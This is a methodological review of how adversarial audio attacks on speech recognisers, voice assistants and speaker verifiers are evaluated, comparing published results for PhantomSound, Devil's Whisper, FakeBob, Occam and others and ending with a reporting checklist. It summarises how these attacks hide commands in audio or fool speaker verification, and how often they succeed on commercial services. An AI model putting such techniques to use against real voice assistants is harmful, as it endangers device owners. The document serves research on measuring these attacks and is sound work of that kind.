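The same steps work for other groupings. The tester draws commands when several examples share a target command, or speakers when several recordings come from the same person, and keeps every example belonging to each one drawn. The toolkit by Ferrer and Riera, *Confidence intervals for evaluation in machine learning*, does this for any grouping the tester labels.

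Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured the effect of ignoring correlation within groups of recordings. They simulated two speech recognisers whose errors were correlated within blocks, as they might be for recordings of one speaker. With blocks of five recordings and a correlation of 0.4, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference between the recognisers only 76.9% of the time. With blocks of 30, the figure was 41.2%. Resampling whole blocks raised coverage to about 95% in both cases.

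The bootstrap doesn't work well when a test has too few groups, though. PhantomSound's complete untargeted examples worked on every play on all four services, so every resample would also show 100% and the interval would have no width. The exact method gives a lower limit of 86% for 25 independent successes and 48% for five. The real limit is closer to 48% the more alike the plays of one example are, but that similarity can't be estimated from a test with no failures. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also produced poor intervals when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly was reliable across sample sizes.

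### One hundred other voices

PhantomSound's test on other speakers shows how the choice of sample can change the conclusion. Four perturbations made for one man's voice changed the transcript for 98% of the other men and 74% of the women.

The test used recordings of 50 men and 50 women. If each speaker counts once, the transcript changed for 49 of the men (Wilson interval about 90% to nearly 100%) and 37 of the women (60% to 84%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference (p < 0.001). A tester who had sampled only men would have reported that the perturbations work on almost anyone, and replaying the examples hundreds of times with the same man's voice would not have revealed the lower success rate for women.

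The targeted rate was above 50% for men and below 40% for women, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the rate depends on whether the new and original speakers have the same gender. This evidence is weaker: counts of 26 and 19 of 50, for instance, would give a p-value of about 0.23. Because every perturbation was made for a man, the design also can't show whether women's voices are harder to attack with any perturbation or whether perturbations transfer badly between men and women in both directions. Perturbations made for several women and tested on both groups would distinguish between these explanations.

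Results in these data can also be alike because they share a perturbation, not just because they share a speaker. There were only four perturbations, all from one voice, which is too few to show how well PhantomSound's perturbations transfer in general, even with recordings of a hundred speakers.

Speaker verification has the same difficulty, since each trial pairs an enrolled voice with a test voice and both may recur in other trials. Ferrer and Riera recommend a joint bootstrap, which resamples both the enrolled and the test voices. *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence* (Wu and Kacker, 2024) uses a two-layer bootstrap because evaluations reuse the same people to get more trials.

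### What to vary and what to repeat

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise speech researchers to test under conditions like those in which the system will be used, including its microphones, background noises and languages. They also recommend reporting results separately for groups such as women and men, older and younger people, and native and non-native speakers. When testing an attack, the tester should vary the victims, phrases, rooms, devices and test dates, since commercial services change.

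PhantomSound's distance and loudness tests used only one perturbation, for "turn right", which Guo and colleagues played ten times under each condition. Other perturbations plausibly also work better from nearby, but the success rates at each distance were measured only for this one.

A tester can vary the victim, room and device without testing every combination. With 24 examples, they could use 24 victims and spread them evenly over four rooms and three devices. The overall rate would reflect all these conditions, but each room would have only six examples, too few to compare rooms.

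Repeats are worthwhile when a new example is expensive and a play is cheap. Miller gives the variance of the average score for n items tried K times each as

variance = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between items and W is the average variance between tries of the same item. More repeats shrink only the second part. If the examples' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two plays per example instead of one reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of plays can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On this assumption, PhantomSound's 25 plays are worth about 11 independent ones.

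The best number of plays also depends on cost:

K = √((cost of a new example / cost of a play) × (W / B))

A targeted PhantomSound example takes about ten minutes to make on Google's service. If a play takes half a minute, the formula gives about six plays per example. Here is what a tester could do in five hours:

| Plays per example | Examples | Total plays | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 9.4 points |
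| 6 | 23 | 138 | 7.0 points |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 8.6 points |

The last row has the most plays but not the smallest error. PhantomSound's five plays per example were therefore reasonable, and the test mainly needed more examples. If making an example took only one minute, the best number of plays would fall to two.

A tester rarely knows B and W in advance, but can estimate them roughly from a pilot that plays perhaps ten examples a few times each. NIST describes mixed models that separate the two kinds of variance in the full results.

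If the tester used the pilot examples to adjust the attack, for instance to choose the loudspeaker's volume, they should leave those examples out of the final count. Ferrer and colleagues warn that results on data used for such decisions are too optimistic. The tester should also fix the number of trials before the final test, because someone who stops as soon as the rate looks good tends to report too high a rate.

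## Comparing attacks that used different success criteria

The same attack can get very different scores in different papers. Devil's Whisper has a success rate of 54% in one paper and 100% in another, while FakeBob's rate falls from 99% to 0.5%. Boundary Attack never finishes in one comparison and always succeeds in another. Differences in set-up and counting explain much of these gaps, though some causes can no longer be separated.

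### Devil's Whisper: 54% or 100%

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid spoken commands in songs and sent the files to four transcription services. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the attack on a partly different set of services.

| Service | Original test, October 2019 | Rerun, published 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Microsoft | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
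| IBM | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| Amazon | 4 of 10 | not tested |
| Alibaba | not tested | 3 of 10 |
| Tencent | not tested | 4 of 10 |
| iFLYTEK | not tested | 7 of 10 |

The rerun's 54% is the average across its five services. Guo and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the attack in one table, but another of their tables includes the result of 4 out of 10 for Amazon.

Missing confidence scores may explain part of the gap. Devil's Whisper normally uses these scores to choose the recordings that train its surrogate. Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK don't return them, so Zheng and colleagues skipped that step for those services. The attack succeeded in 14 of 30 cases there (47%) and in 13 of 20 on Google and Microsoft (65%), where they followed the original method. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

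Google's result is harder to explain, because both teams attacked the same Google model, the one for short commands and searches, and both had its confidence scores. Their different ways of counting could account for the whole gap. Chen and colleagues had five songs to try for each command and counted the command as successful if at least one example worked. They report that at least two of the five worked for each command. Zheng and colleagues counted individual examples. If only two songs in five work for each command, a tester who picks one at random will succeed 40% of the time, even though every command has a working example. A result of 5 in 10 is consistent with that.

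Another difference was that the original commands began with "Okay Google". Chen and colleagues had also dropped five other songs because the hidden commands were easier to notice in them, and Google may have updated its recogniser between the tests. Nobody can now separate these causes because the 2019 recogniser is no longer available.

Results on devices depend even more on the success criterion. Chen and colleagues report success for 98% of commands, counting an example as successful if the device obeys it at least twice in up to 30 plays. All ten commands met this criterion on Google Assistant, but the examples worked on only 120 of 300 plays (40%).

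Guo and colleagues compare that 10 of 10 for Devil's Whisper with PhantomSound's 12 of 25, which counts plays. When both are counted in plays, PhantomSound is slightly ahead, with 48% to Devil's Whisper's 40%. The commands, rooms and examples differ, so this doesn't show that PhantomSound is better. Guo and colleagues report raw counts without significance tests. After correction for the eight comparisons, Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a clear difference only for Google Assistant, where the apparent advantage of Devil's Whisper comes from the counting rule.

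For the transcription services, the same table also compares PhantomSound examples played through a loudspeaker with Devil's Whisper examples sent as files.

### FakeBob: 99% or 0.5%

FakeBob makes one person's voice pass as another's by following the scores that a speaker recogniser returns. Its developers reported a 99% success rate for targeted attacks in 2021. Zheng and colleagues then tried 200 FakeBob examples in each of four tests on commercial services:

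| Test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, identify the speaker as a chosen person | 0 of 200 |
| Microsoft, verify the speaker as a chosen person | 0 of 200 |
| Jingdong, verify the speaker as a chosen person | 2 of 200 |
| Microsoft, identify the speaker as anyone else | 2 of 200 |

The average is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, although the text of their paper gives 1%.

The main difference is probably access again. Jingdong's service returned only "accept" or "reject", and Microsoft's added a confidence level of low, normal or high. Neither returned the detailed score that FakeBob uses to guide its search. The 0.5% therefore seems to measure how well finished examples transfer to an unfamiliar system, not how well FakeBob's search works when it can see scores.

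Access may not be the only cause. FakeBob's developers got better results than these, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that Microsoft later upgraded its service.

FakeBob's perturbations were also very quiet. Its few successes had average signal-to-noise ratios of 35 and 40 decibels, compared with about 14 for Occam on the same services. Relative to the carrier, FakeBob's perturbations had less than a hundredth of the energy of Occam's. Louder perturbations might have transferred more often, but Zheng and colleagues report no test of this.

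### Boundary Attack: no successes or no failures

Boundary Attack was one of the first label-only attacks on image classifiers. It starts from an input that already gives the wrong output and moves it towards the original while keeping the output wrong. Guo and colleagues call it "brute force" and list it as needing infinitely many queries for an untargeted attack on DeepSpeech. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, all 10 of its targeted attacks succeeded on every system, including DeepSpeech.

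The results contradict each other because the attacks started from different audio. Guo and colleagues started from random noise, and the recogniser returned only empty transcripts for it. Zheng and colleagues started from synthetic speech of the target command, which guaranteed that the attack would succeed.

The two papers also seem to treat empty transcripts differently. Zheng and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful if the output differs from the original transcript. An empty transcript meets that definition, so random noise would count as a success before the search began. Guo and colleagues evidently required the output to contain some words. An untargeted attack that starts from noise could therefore score 0% or 100% on the same recogniser, depending on this rule.

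### PhantomSound's 95% saving over Occam

Guo and colleagues say that PhantomSound uses 95% fewer queries than Occam for targeted attacks, based on 1,500 queries against 30,000. But 1,500 is the average for PhantomSound's successful searches, while 30,000 is Occam's full query budget, which it always uses. Occam starts from a recording of the target command, so it could also stop after 1,500 queries, though the perturbation would be louder than after 30,000.

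Zheng and colleagues don't report how much louder it would be on commercial services. On DeepSpeech, Occam's signal-to-noise ratio rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so most of the later queries probably improved it only slightly. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) nevertheless treat the query budget as a requirement in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, writing that Occam requires up to 30,000 queries to compromise a commercial service.

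The query budget was also smaller on Google's service, at 10,000, and PhantomSound averaged 1,997 queries there. The next table shows how the service and the queries used in failed searches affect the reduction in queries. It assumes that PhantomSound succeeds 68% of the time and stops unsuccessful searches after 3,000 queries.

| Comparison | PhantomSound | Occam | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,500 | 30,000 | 95% |
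| Including failed searches | 2,900 | 30,000 | 90% |
| Google only | 1,997 | 10,000 | 80% |
| Google only, including failed searches | 3,400 | 10,000 | 66% |

The success rates are also hard to compare. Occam's starting point guarantees its 100%. Guo and colleagues say they accepted a lower success rate for PhantomSound in return for fewer queries, but they don't explain which trials produced the 68%. Their list of targeted attacks shows success in 14 of 16 combinations of command and service, or 88%. Their loudspeaker test also gives 68% for targeted perturbations on Google's service, though this may be a coincidence.

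The two attacks also had different tasks. PhantomSound changed part of a spoken command, for instance from "kitchen lights off" to "kitchen lights on". Occam had to get a song or a passage of read speech recognized as an unrelated command, such as "take a picture". But PhantomSound could add only short sounds, while Occam could alter the whole recording. The comparison table gives no distortion for either attack.

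PhantomSound probably needs fewer queries for its task than Occam needs for its own. Finding out which needs fewer for the same task would require running both on the same carriers and targets and stopping them at the same loudness.

### Untargeted attacks

Comparing published numbers in the same way for untargeted attacks would suggest that Occam needs about a third fewer queries than PhantomSound. Zheng and colleagues gave Occam 200 queries per example, and it changed the transcript every time, with average signal-to-noise ratios from 28.68 decibels on Microsoft's service to 40.46 on iFLYTEK's. PhantomSound averaged about 300 queries (345 on Google's service and 251 on Microsoft's).

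These two figures are also hard to compare. The 200 queries are again a fixed budget, while the 300 are an average. The carriers differ too. Zheng and colleagues took theirs from songs and read speech, while many of PhantomSound's were single words such as "yes" and "right". Any change to the transcript counts as a success, so a longer recording gives the attack more chances. If a perturbation had a 10% chance of changing each word, independently of the others, it would change a one-word command 10% of the time and a ten-word sentence 65% of the time.

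Guo and colleagues don't give a signal-to-noise ratio for their 148 untargeted examples, so readers can't tell whether PhantomSound's extra queries produced a quieter sound than Occam's. PhantomSound also produces a short sound that can be played separately from the carrier, which Occam doesn't attempt.

### Seven attacks on the same budget

Zheng and colleagues' own comparison of targeted attacks is much fairer. They ran seven attacks on five transcription services with the same ten commands. The attacks that search by querying the service had 30,000 queries per example, or 10,000 on Google's service. Devil's Whisper instead used its queries to train a surrogate model.

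| Attack | Successes | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Occam | 50 of 50 | 14.37 dB |
| Boundary Attack | 50 of 50 | 8.53 dB |
| Evolutionary attack | 50 of 50 | 7.11 dB |
| Differential evolution | 50 of 50 | 6.37 dB |
| HopSkipJump | 50 of 50 | 6.33 dB |
| Opt-Attack | 50 of 50 | 6.17 dB |
| Devil's Whisper | 27 of 50 | 9.23 dB |

The first six attacks all start from the target command, so their success rates are equal by construction. Their budgets are also equal, so they differ only in signal-to-noise ratio. Occam's average ratio is 5.84 decibels higher than that of Boundary Attack, the next best label-only attack, so its perturbations have about a quarter of the energy. Occam's ratio is higher on all five services, by 2 decibels on Microsoft's and more than 8 on Google's and Alibaba's.

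Occam and the evolutionary attack use the same basic search method, but the evolutionary attack changes the whole recording at once, while Occam splits the samples into groups and works on one group at a time. The gap of about 7 decibels in Occam's favor suggests that the grouping matters a great deal.

The ranking holds only for this task. When the attacks had 200 queries and any change to the transcript counted as success, the evolutionary attack came within about 2 decibels of Occam on every service, and Boundary Attack beat Occam on iFLYTEK's service, with 42.66 decibels against 40.46. Changing a transcript in any way is easy enough that a simpler search works nearly as well.

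Devil's Whisper fits the design less well, because its average signal-to-noise ratio covers only the 27 successes and its original version needed far fewer queries. On Microsoft's service, Occam had the higher signal-to-noise ratio (10.74 decibels against 9.91), but in a separate listening test, people reported hearing talking in more of Occam's examples (40%, against 26% for Devil's Whisper). Occam's examples for that test had taken 200,000 queries each, so they should have been at least as quiet as those in the main comparison.

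### Making a fair comparison

A tester should first run both attacks against the same version of the target, in the same period, with the same carriers and target phrases, and with the same information returned by each query. If only one attack normally uses scores, the tester can run both with labels only, then rerun the score-based one with scores. The difference between that attack's two results shows how much the scores help.

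The next step is to save every output and score both attacks by the same rule. The 300 plays of Devil's Whisper on Google Assistant show how much the scoring rule matters. The middle row applies the formula for repeated tries to each example separately.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The device obeys at least twice in up to 30 plays | 10 of 10 examples |
| The device obeys at least once in three plays | about 7 of 10 examples |
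| Each play counts separately | 120 of 300 plays |

Zheng and colleagues used the three-play rule for NI-Occam, which succeeded with 4 of 10 examples on Google Assistant. Under that rule, Devil's Whisper is still ahead, but by 7 to 4 instead of 10 to 4. It also had the advantage of being able to query Google's transcription service in advance, while NI-Occam sent no queries.

Once the attacks are scored the same way, the tester can hold two of the three main quantities (success, queries and distortion) constant and compare the third. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they compared Devil's Whisper with a simple attack that mixes ordinary synthetic speech into a song. Neither attack's recordings needed further queries when played, so they matched success first and then distortion.

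The first comparison adjusted the volume of the song until the simple mixtures worked about as often as Devil's Whisper (42 of 80 plays for the mixtures, 46 of 80 for Devil's Whisper). The mixtures then had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 3.3 decibels, compared with 10.9 for Devil's Whisper. The second comparison gave each mixture about the same signal-to-noise ratio as the corresponding Devil's Whisper example, and seven of the eight mixtures failed in all ten plays.

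The exception was "take a picture", for which the simple mixture worked on 9 of 10 plays and Devil's Whisper on 5 at the same signal-to-noise ratio. But 60% of listeners could identify the command in a simple mixture at a similar ratio, and none could in the Devil's Whisper version. So a comparison at equal signal-to-noise ratio can still be unfair if one sound is much easier to understand.

Comparing attacks at a single fixed point can hide a change in their ranking, so plotting a curve is better. For attacks that start from the target command, the tester can plot signal-to-noise ratio against the number of queries, as Zheng and colleagues did for DeepSpeech. For other attacks, a plot of success rate against queries at a fixed loudness limit is more useful. If the curves of two attacks cross, the better attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

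One attack is better overall only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. With S for the success rate, Q for queries and D for distortion, attack A beats attack B if

S_A ≥ S_B, Q_A ≤ Q_B and D_A ≤ D_B,

with a real difference in at least one of the three. For attacks played through a loudspeaker, the false-accept rate under a liveness detector is a fourth condition. By this rule, Occam beats Boundary Attack in the targeted test on commercial services. Occam and Devil's Whisper can't be ranked, because Occam succeeded more often and Devil's Whisper used fewer queries. The published results don't rank Occam and PhantomSound either. An attacker who cares much more about one measure than the others can still choose between them.

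### Tuning the older attacks

Researchers usually know their own attack best and have spent months improving it, so an older attack run with default settings may lose only because it was tuned less. Zheng and colleagues say they carefully tuned one of Occam's settings because it strongly affected the search, but they describe no similar effort for the other attacks. They also had to remove an image-only step from the evolutionary attack. Occam's lead is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, but tuning could easily change some of the smaller differences among the other attacks.

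A fair test would tune every attack using the same number of trial settings on the same pilot recordings, then compare the attacks on new recordings. Before that, the tester should try to reproduce each older attack's published result on its original target. If the attack fails there too, the new implementation may be faulty. This check is possible for open-source recognisers but often not for commercial ones.

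Some attacks are poor baselines however well they are tuned. Chen and colleagues tried examples from CommanderSong, a white-box attack, on four voice assistants, and none worked in 80 plays. This shows that the examples don't transfer to those assistants, but it is little evidence of how Devil's Whisper compares with other attacks on closed systems.

### Commercial services change

Companies can update a recogniser without telling anyone. Chen and colleagues' adversarial examples for seven commands worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. They then played Siri eight simple mixtures of speech and song, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple might have changed Siri to ignore speech over music. Without this control, they might have thought that Apple had fixed a weakness specific to adversarial examples.

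Siri was not immune to commands in music after that. NI-Occam, which also uses songs, later worked on it for six of ten commands.

Wang and colleagues retested two older methods of making commands hard for people to understand. The first rebuilds a command from its speech features, and the second includes reversing short stretches of the sound.

| Method | Sent as files to three services | Played to five voice assistants |
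|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from speech features | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Reversed in time | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |

The results from the files alone suggest that these services are still vulnerable to methods that are several years old, but the results from the assistants suggest the opposite. Updates to the assistants may partly explain this, but the loudspeaker was also 50 centimetres away, and the recognisers understood none of the disguised wake-up phrases in the first method. A test at one date can't separate the effects of updates from those of the room and the wake-up phrase.

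After the target system is updated, replaying a saved example shows whether that recording still works, but testing the method requires making a new example. An attack that trains a surrogate model on the target's answers may also need to retrain it, and the tester should count the queries used for retraining.

The safest way to compare a new attack with an old one is to run both over the same period, alternating between them so that any update to the service affects both. Suppose an old attack has a published success rate of 80% but succeeds only 50% of the time today, while a new attack succeeds 70% of the time. The new attack is better against the current service, even though its success rate is lower than the old attack's published rate.

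Outsiders can't archive a commercial recogniser, but they can archive nearly everything else in a test. The most useful items are the audio files, the complete answer to each query, the date, and the model's name and settings. Chen and colleagues recorded the software and equipment in their device tests, but couldn't find version numbers for the transcription services. They also put their code and sample recordings online, which allowed Guo and colleagues to use ten of the recordings in their liveness test.

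Sending a fixed set of clean recordings to the service on every test date also helps, because if their transcripts change, the recogniser has changed. Running the attack on an open-source recogniser with saved weights gives later researchers at least one result they can reproduce exactly.

### Baselines and benchmarks in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still compare attacks in different ways. Makarov and colleagues limit a spectrogram norm, and Nafez and colleagues limit the signal-to-noise ratio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* comes closest to tuning attacks equally, because it runs each attack at the strongest settings that meet the paper's limits on predicted sound quality. The seven versions of Hussain and colleagues' attack differ widely in distortion, so differences in their success may partly reflect loudness.

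Each of these choices is reasonable within its own paper, but the results are hard to put in one table because an attack that meets one paper's limit might fail another's.

The ASVspoof contests give researchers who build fake-speech detectors a shared benchmark, with common recordings, labels and scoring rules. Attacks on commercial speech recognisers don't seem to have a widely used equivalent. The closest thing is an informal list of commands. Nearly all of Zheng and colleagues' ten commands also appear in Chen and colleagues' lists, and Fang and colleagues use at least five of them, including "call my wife" and "take a picture". But the three teams chose different services, budgets and rules for success.

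A shared benchmark could fix the carriers, the commands, the scoring code and a few query budgets, and include open-source recognisers with saved weights. Commercial services could be an optional part with dated results. The organisers would also need to keep some carriers and commands secret until the final test, because researchers might otherwise tune their attacks to the public ones.

### Reporting checklist

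| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access | What each query returned, including any scores; what the attacker knew about the target |
| Target | Service or device, model name, version, settings and test dates |
| Carriers and targets | Source and length of recordings, exact target phrases, how they were chosen |
| Success rule | Exact match or permitted errors; treatment of homophones and empty transcripts; acceptance threshold for a speaker verifier |
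| Counting | Whether plays, examples or commands count; tries allowed for each; every exclusion |
| Queries | Mean, median and limit; queries from failed searches and surrogate training; rejected or empty answers |
| Distortion | Formula, sample scale, duration and sampling rate; median and loudest cases; whether failures are included |
| Listening test | Number of listeners, playback level, questions and results for clean recordings |
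| Playback | Loudspeaker, microphone, distance, sound level and background noise |
| Liveness detection | Detector, training data and threshold; false-accept and false-reject rates; joint success |
| Clean controls | Results for unaltered recordings sent or played in the same way |
| Older attacks | Code and settings used, changes made, tuning effort, and whether the original result could be reproduced |
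| Uncertainty | Number of independent examples, repeats of each, and confidence intervals that allow for grouping |
| Archive | Audio, complete outputs, scores, dates and scoring code, with access restricted if a working attack could cause harm |
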